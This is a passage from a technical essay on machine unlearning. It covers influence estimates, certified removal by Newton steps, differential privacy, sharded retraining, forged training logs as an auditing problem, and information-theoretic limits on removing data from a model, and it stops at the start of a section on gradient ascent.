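Influence estimates may fail to match the results of retraining because the effects are small, the estimates are poor, or noise distorts the results. Small effects alone are not enough to explain a mismatch, since Koh and Liang's estimates were accurate even for single images out of 55,000. Also, if there were no noise, halving every effect would not change the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results.

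In the MAGIC experiments, the earlier methods did poorly mainly because they gave bad estimates of what would happen in the particular run being tested. All the methods were tested on the same removals with the same fixed seed, yet the correlations were 0.25 for the earlier methods and 0.96 for MAGIC. This is partly because the earlier methods were designed to predict average behaviour over many seeds.

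Noise better explains Basu and colleagues' ImageNet result, and the concrete-strength experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, where averaging over seeds greatly improved the agreement. Both problems probably contribute to LoRIF's 0.397. Noise matters more when effects are small, but low agreement is not evidence that the effects are small. That evidence has to come from direct measurements, such as Banaei and colleagues' comparison of matched documents.

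### Using the formula to remove an example

Guo and colleagues turn the influence function into a removal method in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019). Their method updates the weights with a Newton step, which approximates the loss on the remaining examples by a quadratic function and moves the weights to its minimum.

For the mean of 100 numbers, the gradients of the losses add up to zero at the old mean of 1. The removed number contributed −4, so the gradients of the remaining 99 add up to 4. Their total curvature is 99 × 2 = 198, and the step is −4/198, or about −0.0202. This is exactly the right shift, because the squared loss is quadratic and the step uses the curvature of the remaining data.

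For other losses, the step stops slightly short of the new minimum or goes past it. This leaves a small gradient, whose direction could reveal something about the removed example. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random tilt to the loss before training, which moves the minimum a little in a random direction. Someone who inspects the weights after removal then cannot easily tell whether a small shift comes from the removed example or from the tilt. If the standard deviation of the tilt is ten times the size of the leftover gradient, this is equivalent to a μ of 0.1 in Panda and colleagues' test. The method gives approximate removal, whose epsilon and delta depend on the size of the leftover gradient and the amount of noise.

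For a fixed number of weights and sufficient curvature, weak dependence on any one example makes removal easier. With n training examples, the removal step is about 1/n long, and the error of the quadratic approximation grows with the square of that length, so the leftover gradient of the average loss is only about 1/n². As n grows, the step becomes more accurate and needs less noise to hide what remains, which is the opposite of what the third step of the argument predicts.

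The guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards in every direction by at least a known amount. Such a loss has exactly one minimum for each random tilt, so a small gradient means the weights are close to those that retraining would produce. The minimum curvature also limits the size of the leftover gradient, and the developer can use this limit to choose how much noise to add.

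The loss of a deep network has many minima, as well as flat directions and points that have zero gradient but are not minima. A small gradient after the step therefore does not show that the weights are close to those of a retrained model, or that retraining would reach that region of the loss with the same probability. Without a limit on the error, the developer cannot know how much noise would be enough.

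One option is to apply the step only to the last layer, because its loss is usually convex when the earlier layers are fixed. But the earlier layers were also trained on the example, and Feldman and Zhang's results suggest that most of the example's effect would remain there.

A single step can also work poorly on a convex problem. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies models in which the number of weights grows with the number of examples, n. Even when a developer removes only one example, a single Newton step needs so much added noise that the noise damages the rest of the model. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the noise must be at least about 1/√n after one step, but only about 1/n after two. With a million examples, the second step reduces it from about one thousandth to about one millionth.

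## When leaving the model unchanged counts as removal

A developer can meet the definition of approximate removal by leaving the model unchanged, if the model is already close enough to one retrained without the example. This counts against the third step of the argument, which concludes that an example is hard to remove from a model that depends only weakly on it.

### A guarantee that makes inaction enough

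Differential privacy turns weak dependence into a guarantee. A training procedure A is differentially private, with limits ε and δ, if for every dataset D, every record z in it and every set R of possible models,

P( A(D) ∈ R ) ≤ e^ε · P( A(D∖z) ∈ R ) + δ

P( A(D∖z) ∈ R ) ≤ e^ε · P( A(D) ∈ R ) + δ

Approximate removal requires the same two inequalities, with the output U of the removal method in place of A(D). If the developer leaves the model unchanged, U is A(D), so both inequalities already hold. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of one example from such a model a "no-op", an operation that changes nothing.

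With an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of zero, training on a page makes any outcome at most e^0.1 (about 1.105) times as likely as it would be without that page.

Leaving the model unchanged cannot achieve exact removal in this way, because epsilon and delta would both have to be zero. Adding and removing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so a training procedure with that guarantee would produce the same distribution of models whatever the data, and could not learn anything from it.

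A small effect on the loss is also not enough, because the distributions with and without an example may still not overlap, as with the plain mean. Adding random noise solves this. Suppose a million numbers lie between 0 and 1, so dropping one moves their mean by at most 0.000001. The developer adds noise whose probability density falls by a factor of e for every 0.00001 of distance from zero. Moving the mean by a tenth of that distance changes the density at any value by a factor of at most e^0.1, so epsilon is 0.1. With ten million numbers, a tenth of the noise would give the same guarantee.

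Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, describe the usual method for neural networks, which limits how much each example contributes to an update and then adds random noise. They write that there was still no feasible way to combine a low epsilon with high accuracy. Feldman's theory of rare examples suggests one reason, which is that a low epsilon prevents the model from memorising the rare examples it needs to predict accurately. For example, if a ten-class classifier would guess a singleton's label correctly 10% of the time without training on it, then training on it at an epsilon of 0.1 can raise that to only about 11%.

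Ordinary training does not limit contributions in this way or add noise to match, so it does not provide that guarantee, however well the model generalises. In the earlier example of a dog mislabelled "cat", training on the picture made the wrong label 47.5 times as likely, so epsilon must be at least 3.9 if delta is zero. Leaving an ordinary model unchanged may still be correct for a typical page, but the developer would need separate evidence for that page.

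Developers can train language models with a guarantee of differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a model with one billion weights, trained this way from start to finish on the same mixture of data as Google's Gemma 2 models. At its release it was the largest differentially private language model whose weights anyone could download, though it is small by current standards.

### Many removals

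The guarantee covers one record at a time. Comparing the model with one trained without two records means applying the inequality twice, which squares the factor e^ε. For k records, the basic limit is therefore kε. At an epsilon of 0.1 per record, ten removals give an epsilon of 1 and a factor of about 2.7. A thousand removals give an epsilon of 100 and a factor of about 10⁴³, which is too large to guarantee anything useful because no probability can exceed 1.

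The same calculation applies to a person whose details appear on many pages. If each page counts as one record and 50 pages mention the person, epsilon rises from 0.1 to 5 and the factor rises to about 148.

A model can be close to a retrained one even when the guarantee is too weak to be useful. In the example of the noisy mean, suppose a thousand of the million numbers are 1 and the rest are 0. Removing all the ones moves the mean by 0.001, a hundred times the scale of the noise, so the shift would be obvious. But if the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the developer removes a thousand at random, the mean typically moves by only about 0.000009, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 0.9 instead of 100. Erasure requests do not arrive at random, however, so a developer who relies on the guarantee would have to count them and retrain once the total reaches a preset limit.

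Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues propose a different standard, based on plausible deniability. The developer draws the training data at random from a larger pool, so that each page has a probability p of entering it, and trains with differential privacy. For an observer who knows the pool and sees the model, the probability that a given page was absent is then at least

1 / (1 + e^ε · p/(1 − p))

With p at 1% and epsilon at 1, this is about 97.3%. If the developer promises 80% confidence that none of the requested pages was in the training data, it can leave the model unchanged for at most eight requests. Even with an epsilon of zero, the limit would be 22, because each further request makes it more likely that at least one of the pages was in the data.

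This standard concerns what an observer can infer. A developer that keeps a record of its training data knows whether it used the page, and a person who asks for erasure may not accept a denial that relies on their being unable to tell.

### Skipping examples with little influence

Without a formal guarantee, a developer can try to identify the examples that hardly matter and skip removal only for those. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) ranked training examples in three ways: with Koh and Liang's influence function, with a method called LESS that works with compressed gradients, and with a record of which examples had small gradients from early in training onwards. The record takes almost no extra computation, because training produces the gradients anyway.

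Kleiman and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining models without the lowest-ranked examples and measuring accuracy on those same examples. Estimates of self-influence from LESS generally worked best. Using these estimates, they could leave out about 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and about 8,000 examples from a question-answering dataset, with negligible loss of accuracy. Low-ranked images were most often planes, cars, ships and trucks, and less often animals such as cats and deer, which are harder to tell apart.

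They then applied the rankings to top-scoring methods from a 2023 competition on removal, leaving up to the lowest-ranked 60% of examples off the list to remove. A membership inference attack on the full original list did no better than before. Against the winning method, the attack was 50.9% accurate when the method processed the full list and 50.7% with the shortened one, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Guessing gives 50%. These methods also train further on the data to keep, and shortening that set too cut the running time by up to about half. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer pictures per class, they could skip fewer examples before performance suffered.

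This is weaker evidence for leaving the model unchanged than it may seem. The competition methods changed the whole network, for instance by resetting some layers or adding noise to the weights, so they also disturbed what the model had learned from the skipped examples. The attack was also simple and barely beat guessing even with the full list, so it could have missed traces that a better attack would find.

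Low scores can also be wrong, because the influence formula understates self-influence most for memorised examples. Checking gradients early in training should help, since an example the model can fit only by memorising usually still has a large gradient then. Kleiman and colleagues tested small image classifiers and a question-answering model built on BERT, an older language model, so the shares of removals they could skip may not apply to large language models.

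### Text that survives its own removal

A model may continue a passage from a person's page word for word even if it never trained on that passage. So if the person tests the unchanged model by asking it to continue the passage, an exact match doesn't necessarily show that the model retains anything from their page.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 passages. Liu and colleagues then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. They repeated this for each model size. The retrained models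 still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

Liu and colleagues found near-copies of every such passage they looked up in the original data. A genealogy website, for example, repeats the same sentences on many pages and changes only the surname. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the share fell to about 1%, and more of what remained was predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. This stricter filter removed about 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for the exact one.

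A model can learn a text even from heavily altered copies. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on versions of a passage with about half of the tokens replaced by random ones. A model with only half a billion weights learned to produce the original word for word. A developer who searches the training data for exact copies of a person's page could therefore miss the altered copies from which the model learned the page's wording.

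In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the deletion experiment with a model of 1.5 billion weights. They chose 1,000 passages that an existing model had memorised, replaced every training sequence that contained one of them, and trained a new model on 210 billion tokens. The new model completed 74.4% of the passages according to the main text, but the appendix gives the share only as above 60%. Many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. Both experiments selected passages because a model could already recite them, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary web pages.

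If a model retrained without a passage would still recite it, the original model's recitation is not evidence that leaving the model unchanged failed as removal. However, most of the passages Liu and colleagues deleted did stop appearing word for word after retraining. Ordinary differences between training runs may explain some of this, but for many of these passages the original model probably didn't closely match the retrained one. The experiment deleted all exact copies of tens of thousands of passages at once, so it doesn't show what deleting a single copy would do. Liu and colleagues also warn that removal alone may not stop a model from producing a text. A developer who wants to prevent that may have to block the output separately.

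### Forged training records

A developer who has left the model unchanged might also try to prove that it never used the page. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither the weights nor a record of training can show whether it did.

Suppose the developer logs the batch of examples used in each training step, along with the weights before and after the step. An inspector can recompute any step and compare the result with the log, but has to tolerate small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. To forge the log, the developer looks for a substitute for each batch that contained the page: a batch without the page that would have produced almost the same update. The developer then writes the substitutes into the log and leaves all the weights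 unchanged.

Large batches make it easier to find a different batch that gives nearly the same update. An update averages the contributions of the examples in its batch, so its typical distance from the overall average is proportional to 1/√b, where b is the batch size. Updates from batches of 1,000 are therefore about ten times closer to the overall average than updates from batches of 10, and tend to be closer to each other. Thudi, Jia and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, there are datasets with no examples in common that could have produced the same log.

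Researchers tested forging on a small network trained on handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen image, they tried random batches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the logged weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step typically ended about 0.000001 away from those weights. When they could choose substitutes from only 1,000 other images, the distance stayed below 0.0001. They call these results initial, and a stricter inspection might catch this attack.

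The inspector checks each step starting from the logged weights, so small errors don't build up. Rerunning the forged log from the beginning would probably produce quite different weights, because tiny differences grow during training, as Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 runs showed. But rerunning a genuine log on different hardware could also produce different weights, so a mismatch would not prove forgery.

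Forging works best when no single example has much effect on an update, and Thudi, Jia and colleagues suggest that forging may reflect how stable training is. Removal is therefore harder to verify when a model depends little on any single example, even where that makes removal easier to carry out.

### Whether forging makes removal meaningless

Thudi, Jia and colleagues go further and call approximate removal ill-defined, because the same model can count as both trained and not trained on the page. This is a serious problem for any definition based only on one finished set of weights. It is much less of a problem for a definition that compares distributions, because two distributions can differ even when both can produce the same model.

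They also argue that a developer could choose batches from the remaining data so that the whole distribution of models matches the original one. But this changes the training procedure. A model counts as retrained only if the same procedure runs on the data without the page. The forger instead selects batches to imitate updates that the page helped produce, so information from the page still reaches the model. Forging therefore doesn't change what removal means, but someone who sees only the weights and the log cannot confirm that the page was removed.

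Thudi, Jia and colleagues accept part of this. They conclude that removal makes sense only as a property of the procedure and that outsiders must be able to audit it. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets a developer prove that a particular calculation used particular data. This would not be enough by itself, because a dishonest developer could first find the substitute batches and then honestly run the calculation on them. An auditor would also need to control how the developer chose the data. Differential privacy's guarantee also belongs to the training procedure, so an inspector cannot confirm it from the finished weights.

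### Whether inaction serves the person who asked

Thudi, Jia and colleagues compare training to building a castle from borrowed Lego blocks. Two friends have lent the builder identical blocks, and one wants theirs back. The builder could leave the castle alone and hand over the other friend's unused block, but it is not obvious that this is justifiable.

A person with a right to deletion could object in the same way. They asked the developer to stop using their page, and the developer still uses a model trained on it. They also can't tell whether the developer has a sound guarantee or merely wants to avoid the expense, since the model is unchanged in either case.

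Retraining would give the person who asked for removal almost nothing more than leaving the model unchanged. If the developer trained the original model with differential privacy and a small epsilon, retraining from scratch without the page would produce a model from nearly the same distribution, and no test could reliably distinguish the two. The developer can leave the weights unchanged and still delete the stored copy of the page and keep it out of future training.

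This reply is convincing when the developer trained with a small epsilon, has received few removal requests and has let an outsider check the procedure. It is much weaker for an ordinary model, because the developer can only estimate that the page had little effect. That estimate is least reliable for memorised pages.

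## What exact removal costs and what information it needs

Weak dependence alone does not make removal hard, as the plain average showed. If the developer has kept the total and the count, removing one number from an average of a billion takes no more work than removing one from an average of a hundred.

Some models that make predictions allow the same kind of subtraction. Ridge regression predicts y from x by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty on large weights. With a single weight w, the prediction is wx, and the best weight is

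w = H / (G + λn)

where G is the sum of x² over the n training examples, H is the sum of xy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose n is 100, λ is 0.1, G is 400 and H is 820, so w is 2. To remove an example with an x of 3 and a y of 10, the developer subtracts 9 from G, 30 from H and 1 from n. The new weight is 790/400.9, or about 1.9706, exactly what retraining would give. Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla (2026), in *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation*, point out that the count needs updating as well as the sums. With the old count, the result here would be 1.9701. When there are d inputs instead of one, G becomes a table of d² numbers, but its size still does not depend on the number of examples.

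A large neural network has no such sums to subtract from. In ridge regression, an example adds the same amounts to G and H whatever the other examples are. In a network, its contribution to an update depends on the current weights, and so on every earlier update. If a developer subtracted an example's contribution from update 200, all later updates would still come from weights that the example had helped to set. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that subtraction works when a learning procedure chooses all its queries to the data in advance, and that no efficient procedure of this kind exists for complex models such as deep networks. Removing an example is therefore harder from a network than from a mean because of how the network combines its examples, even when both depend equally weakly on that example.

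### Retraining all or part of the model

A developer who has kept the data can always retrain in full, but this takes a whole training run for each request or batch of requests. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the amount of retraining with a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer splits the data at random into separate parts, called shards, trains a model on each one independently, and combines the models' predictions by majority vote or by averaging their outputs. Each training example affects only the model trained on its shard, so the developer has to retrain only that model to remove it.

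With a million examples in 20 shards, one request means retraining on 49,999 examples instead of 999,999. Several requests will usually fall into different shards. If the developer handles K requests together, with n examples in S shards, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

n(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

For 8 requests this is about 337,000, and for 60 it is about 954,000, which is hardly better than retraining everything.

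Slicing reduces retraining further. The developer adds each shard's data in stages and saves the weights before each stage, so retraining can start from the weights saved just before the stage containing the page. For a single request, this avoids at most a third of the retraining on average.

Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each. This made handling 8 removal requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, and handling 18 requests 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, the same set-up was 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five predictions fell by 19.45 percentage points.

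Each model in the ImageNet experiment trained on few examples of each class. Feldman's theory of rare examples suggests a further reason for the loss of accuracy. If a photograph is the only one of its kind, only one of the 20 models trains on it, and the other 19 can outvote that model. Sharding therefore reduces the computation needed for removal partly by giving up predictions that rely on a single example.

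Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the accuracy lost to sharding by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet and sharding only the CIFAR-100 data used for further training. With ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one point. However, this makes removal fast only for CIFAR-100 images. Removing an ImageNet image would mean retraining the network that all ten models started from. Developers also have to shard the data before training, so the method can't help with an existing model trained without shards.

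### Retraining with a small probability

Ullah, Mai and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability*, developed a method that gets cheaper as the distribution of possible models depends less on each example. They measure this dependence by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any set R of models:

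TV(P, Q) = maximum over R of | P(R) − Q(R) |

A training procedure is total variation stable with constant ρ if adding or removing one example never changes the distribution of its output by more than ρ. Uniform stability limits only the change in loss.

Suppose training can produce only two models, A and B. Training with the page produces each with a probability of 50%. Training without it produces A with a probability of 48% and B with a probability of 52%, so the total variation distance is 0.02. A developer who has B keeps it. A developer who has A keeps it with a probability of 96% and otherwise switches to B. This gives A 48% of the time and B 52% of the time, which exactly matches retraining without the page, but the model changes only 2% of the time. If the developer never switched, the removal would be only approximate.

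This procedure is a coupling, a way of generating two random results together so that each has the right distribution by itself. With the best possible coupling, the probability that the results differ equals the total variation distance between their distributions. In principle, a developer whose training procedure has a ρ of 0.02 needs a different model for at most 2% of requests.

Nobody can list the probabilities of all the networks that training might produce, so Ullah and colleagues couple the training runs with and without the page one step at a time. Their simpler method draws each batch at random and logs it. When someone asks for a page to be removed, the developer checks the log for batches that contained it. If there are none, the run is already a valid run on the remaining data, and the model stays as it is. Otherwise, the developer returns to the first batch that contained the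 page, draws a replacement batch from the remaining data and continues training from there.

With a million pages and 100 batches of 100, a given page has about a 1% chance of being in at least one batch. But this training run uses at most 10,000 of the pages, so it leaves most of the data unused so that removal takes little compute. A language model that trains on every page once would fail the check for every removal request, because every page was in a batch.

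Their second method adds random noise to training, so the developer can often keep the model even if it trained on the page. It works as follows:

1. At each training step, the developer adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the batch's average gradient, uses the result to update the weights, and saves a record of the step.
2. After a request, the developer finds each batch that contained the page, replaces the page with a random example from outside the batch, and works out the new average gradient.
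3. The developer divides the probability density of the saved noisy gradient under the new average by its density under the old one.
4. The developer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below this ratio, the step stands and the check moves on.
5. If a step fails, the developer reflects the noisy gradient about the midpoint of the two averages, and retrains from that step onwards.

The reflection gives an exact result because the noise is symmetric. Gradients that were too likely under the old data are mirror images of those that were too unlikely, so moving the excess probability from the first group to the second gives the right distribution.

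Suppose a developer trains on a billion examples in 10,000 random batches of 100,000, so each example is in one batch on average. If no gradient is longer than 1, replacing an example moves its batch's average gradient by at most 0.00002. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002, this is a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the chance of having to retrain is at most about 0.4%. With ten times as many examples, batches ten times as large and the same noise, that chance falls to about 0.04%. Weaker dependence on each example therefore makes exact removal easier, contrary to the third step of the argument.

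Pages with small gradients are least likely to trigger retraining, and outliers are most likely to. Ullah and colleagues prove that the chance of retraining for one request is at most ρ√T/4, where T is the number of training steps. This bound is worse than the ideal ρ because checking each step separately does not give the best possible coupling.

The removal is exact even for deep networks, because exactness requires only that the training loss be a sum or average over examples. The limit on how often the developer must retrain also requires a maximum gradient length, which the developer can enforce by shortening longer gradients. Ullah and colleagues need a convex loss with a smoothly changing slope only to prove that the trained model is accurate. For a deep network, the developer would have to test accuracy instead.

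The noise could reduce that accuracy considerably. In the example, a model with a billion weights would receive noise with a length of about 63 at every step, while the average gradient has a length of at most 1. Some of this noise cancels over many steps, but Ullah and colleagues' accuracy guarantee for this method still gets worse as the number of weights grows.

As published, the second method saves the weights, gradients, noise and batch for every step. In this example, the weights alone would fill 40 terabytes at four bytes per weight. Developers can't use the method on a model they trained without adding the noise and saving these records.

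### When only the model remains

Someone who downloads a model with public weights usually has neither its training data nor a record of its training. To remove a page, they would have to work from the model alone, which Radić and colleagues show is sometimes impossible.

Their simplest example is a classifier for points on a line. Points to the right of some unknown boundary are positive, and points to the left are negative. The learner places its threshold at the leftmost positive training point. Suppose one dataset has positive points at 3, 7 and 12, and another has them at 3, 9 and 12. Both produce a threshold of 3. Retraining without the point at 3 gives a threshold of 7 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. A model-only method receives the same input in both cases, a threshold of 3 and a request to remove 3, so it can't give the right answer for both.

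This learner generalises well. It misclassifies a new point only if that point is positive and lies to the left of every positive training point. If all the points are independent draws from one distribution, the probability of this is at most 1/(n + 1) with n training points, or 0.1% with 999.

Radić and colleagues turn the example into a general theorem. Suppose J different datasets produce the same trained model, but removing the same examples from each should lead to J models that are far apart. Let u be the probability that the method moves a model far from where it was when there is nothing to remove. For approximate removal with a delta of zero, their theorem gives

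e^ε ≥ J(1 − u) and e^ε ≥ (1 − 1/J)/u

The probability u appears because the definition lets the method add noise to the retrained model before the comparison. Without a limit on u, a method could satisfy the definition by always returning the same useless model.

With two datasets and a u of 1%, the second inequality gives an epsilon of at least 3.9. The method produces the same distribution of outputs for both datasets, so for at least one of them it misses the right model at least half the time. The retrained model, after any added noise, misses only 1% of the time. The first probability is at least 50 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. Exact removal requires an epsilon of zero, which is possible here only if u is at least one half.

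The theorem also applies to more widely used models, such as the hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Radić and colleagues construct pairs of datasets that produce the same model, but removing one shared example from both should produce models that are arbitrarily far apart. If the removal method adds a fixed amount of noise, no finite epsilon can hold for every dataset.

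### How much the model would have to remember

A model that supports model-only removal must contain enough information to give the right answer to every request it might receive. For the threshold learner, Radić and colleagues divide N possible positions into n equal stretches and place one training point at random in each. An ordinary threshold then carries log(N/n) bits of information about the dataset. To support exact removal of up to m points, where m is at most n/2, the model must carry at least

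m log(N/n) bits

Approximate removal lowers this somewhat, but the requirement is still on the order of m log(N/n) if the allowed error is small.

With a million positions and 1,000 points, the ordinary threshold carries about 10 bits. Supporting the removal of up to 500 points takes at least 4,980 bits, about half the information in the whole dataset. Removing the leftmost positive point reveals the second, removing the first two reveals the third, and so on, so a model that handles all these removals correctly must contain all those points.

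The large storage requirement comes from preparing for many removals. A developer who promises to remove only one point just needs to store the second-leftmost positive point along with the threshold, which takes about 10 more bits and doesn't change any predictions.

### Weights that carry no information

Ridge regression provides a more extreme case, in which the trained weights are always zero. Radić and colleagues use a model with a separate weight for each category, and labels of +1 or −1. In their version the penalty λ does not grow with the number of examples, so the weight for a category with c examples is

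(sum of labels) / (c + λ)

If a category has equally many +1 and −1 labels, its weight is zero regardless of the number of examples, c. Removing one +1 label leaves a sum of −1 and c − 1 examples, so the new weight should be −1/(c − 1 + λ). With λ = 1, this is −1/2 if the category had two examples, −1/4 if it had four and −1/6 if it had six, so the new weight can't be determined from the old weight alone.

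In the proof, each pair of categories shares eight examples. The first category has two, four or six of them, chosen at random, and the second has the rest, so the total number of examples doesn't reveal the individual counts. Every weight in the trained model is zero whatever the counts are, so the model contains no information about them. But the correct result of removing one example depends on the counts. To support exact removal, the model must therefore store at least log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits for every eight examples, or about 1,585 bits for 8,000 examples.

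If the developer stores the sum and the count for each category, removal becomes a subtraction again, because the only missing information was the number of other examples.

One example has a fairly large effect in this construction because the categories are so small. If every example had a thousand copies, the three possible answers would be −0.0005, −0.00025 and about −0.00017, and leaving the weight at zero would be wrong by at most 0.0005. Weak dependence makes the error from model-only removal tiny, but exact removal is still impossible from the model alone because the three answers differ.

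### Pages that the model never trained on

The missing information may even be about pages outside the training data. Developers often filter out near-duplicates before training, and Jayraj and colleagues show that removing one page can change which others pass the filter.

Suppose a collection contains pages a, b and c, in that order. Page b resembles a, and c resembles b, but c does not resemble a. The filter that Jayraj and colleagues study excludes any page that resembles an earlier one, even if the earlier page was excluded. The model therefore trains only on a. If the owner of b asks for its removal and the filter is run again on the remaining pages, it keeps both a and c. The model retrained on those pages differs from the original, even though the original never trained on b.

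Jayraj and colleagues tested this on 1,001 records from AskUbuntu, a question-and-answer site, using 51 similarity cutoffs. At 13 of them, deleting an excluded record admitted another. A filter that compared pages only with those it had already kept would have admitted c from the start. The effect matters only if the filter counts as part of the training procedure that the developer must repeat.

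Promising to support one more deletion can greatly increase the information a developer must keep. Jayraj and colleagues construct a ridge regression problem in which every excluded candidate resembles b + 1 earlier records. If the developer promises to support only b deletions, no candidate can ever enter the training data, and the developer can discard all the candidates' private details. If it promises to support b + 1, it must keep them all. With 16 candidates that each have 1,024 private bits, the requirement rises from zero to 16,384 bits, even though the trained model is the same.

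### How far this supports the original claim

These results support one version of the claim that good generalisation makes removal hard. A model can generalise well and still contain too little information for anyone to remove an example exactly using the model alone.

But weak dependence on the removed example is not the reason this is impossible. With the threshold learner, the point that is difficult to remove is the one at 3, which determines the whole model. The point at 12 has no effect while the point at 3 is present, and removing it is trivial because the threshold stays at 3 with or without it. In the ridge regression case, removal requires a count of the other examples, whether their effect is large or small.

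The developer can store the missing information without changing any predictions, so good generalisation isn't what makes removal hard either. For example, a model that stores a threshold of 3 and a note that the next point is 7 generalises exactly as well as a model that stores only the threshold.

A more sympathetic reading is that training helps a model generalise by discarding details that don't matter for prediction, and removal may need some of those details. Radić and colleagues note that a learner could make removal possible from the model alone by encoding its entire dataset in the model. They leave open whether what large networks already memorise could serve this purpose.

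Large language models can't store all their training data. A model with a billion 16-bit weights holds at most 16 billion bits. If it trains on 4 trillion tokens, and each adds about 3 bits that can't be predicted from the preceding tokens, the data contain about 12 trillion bits, or 750 times what the model can hold. Most of that information is therefore missing from the model, but this doesn't establish how much of it a removal method would need. Radić and colleagues leave that calculation for current architectures to future work, and nobody appears to have done it yet for a large language model.

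### What a developer would have to store

Radić and colleagues' bounds concern information inside the model. In *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) ask how much a developer must store in any form. They mainly study the yes-or-no task of deciding whether at least one rule in a given class labels all the remaining examples correctly.

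For thresholds on a line, the developer must store a number of bits proportional to n if requests can cover any number of examples. This is within a logarithmic factor of storing the whole dataset, even though thresholds are among the easiest rules to learn. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove more generally that the number of bits must be at least proportional to the smaller of n and the eluder dimension. This dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs where, for each input, two rules can agree on all the earlier ones and still disagree on that one. For thresholds, the sequence can include every position on the line.

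To prove lower bounds on how much information a developer must store for exact removal, researchers encode a long secret string in the dataset and choose removal requests whose correct answers reveal the string. Whatever the developer stores must then be about as long as the string.

The developer needs far less information for a single removal. If some rule already fits all the examples, it still fits after any removal. If no rule fits, the developer needs to store only the examples whose individual removal would change the answer. Linear classifiers with 1,000 inputs have at most 1,002 such examples, regardless of the dataset's size. The storage requirement can grow exponentially with the number of removals. These bounds depend on the class of rules, while those of Radić and colleagues depend on the learning procedure and also cover regression. Neither set of results gives a figure for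 a large neural network.

Another option is to spread the storage among the people who supplied the data. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving each contributor a small encrypted "ticket" to return with a removal request. In the threshold example, the owner of 3 could hold a ticket that names 7 as the next positive point, and the owner of 7 a ticket that names 12. If both ask for removal, the tickets identify 12 as the next positive point. The developer then stores very little, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that this arrangement can need far less space than central storage. It would be difficult to use for a language model because the developer would have to issue tickets to the owners of billions of web pages.

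### Matching a smaller dataset

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, avoid much of the storage by redefining removal. Their definition protects against an observer who can see everything the developer's system stores after the removal but cannot see data the developer has discarded.

For every dataset D, there must be a subset D′ that is fixed before any removal requests arrive. After the developer removes any set of examples U, everything left in the system must have the same distribution as if the developer had trained on D′ without U. If D′ is the whole dataset, this requirement is at least as strict as the usual definition.

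Suppose a developer picks 100 examples at random from a million, trains on those and discards the rest. Removing one of the 100 means retraining on the other 99, while removing a discarded example requires no action. This is not exact removal under the usual definition, because repeating the procedure on the remaining 999,999 examples would mean training on 100 examples, not 99. Under Lu and colleagues' definition, the 100 examples serve as D′ and the removal counts as exact.

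The same approach works for a support vector machine, whose boundary depends only on the few training examples closest to it. The developer can store just those and remove any other example without recomputing the boundary. Lu and colleagues also give an algorithm for linear classifiers that stores only a small part of a large dataset. They cite Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' proof that exact removal under the usual definition would require storing the whole dataset.

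The resulting model may differ from one retrained on all the remaining data, so this is a weaker guarantee than exact removal as defined at the start. It also relies on observers not knowing the discarded examples. Suppose the threshold learner keeps only the point at 3 and then removes it. Someone who knows from another source that 7 was in the original dataset can infer that the dataset also had a positive point further left, because otherwise the learner would have kept 7. Language models learn largely from public web pages, which many others can also collect, and usually train on nearly all of their text instead of a small subset.

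## Why editing out a typical example disturbs other predictions

Most exact removal methods need preparation before or during training, so developers can't apply them to an existing large network. They usually edit the trained weights instead, by gradient ascent, fine-tuning or both. Gradient ascent can damage the model's predictions on other examples, especially when the removed example resembles many of them. This seems to support the claim that good generalisation makes removal hard, but most of the support comes from making a model predict an example badly, which is a different task from making it match a model retrained without that example.

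### Gradient ascent and fine-tuning

Training lowers the loss by moving the weights against its gradient. Gradient ascent moves them the other way, along the gradient of the example to be removed, so the loss on that example rises. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the remaining data, in the hope that the effect of the missing example will fade. Chang and Khanna analyse a rule that mixes the two:

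new weights = old weights − η [ (1 − α) · g_keep − α · g_remove ]

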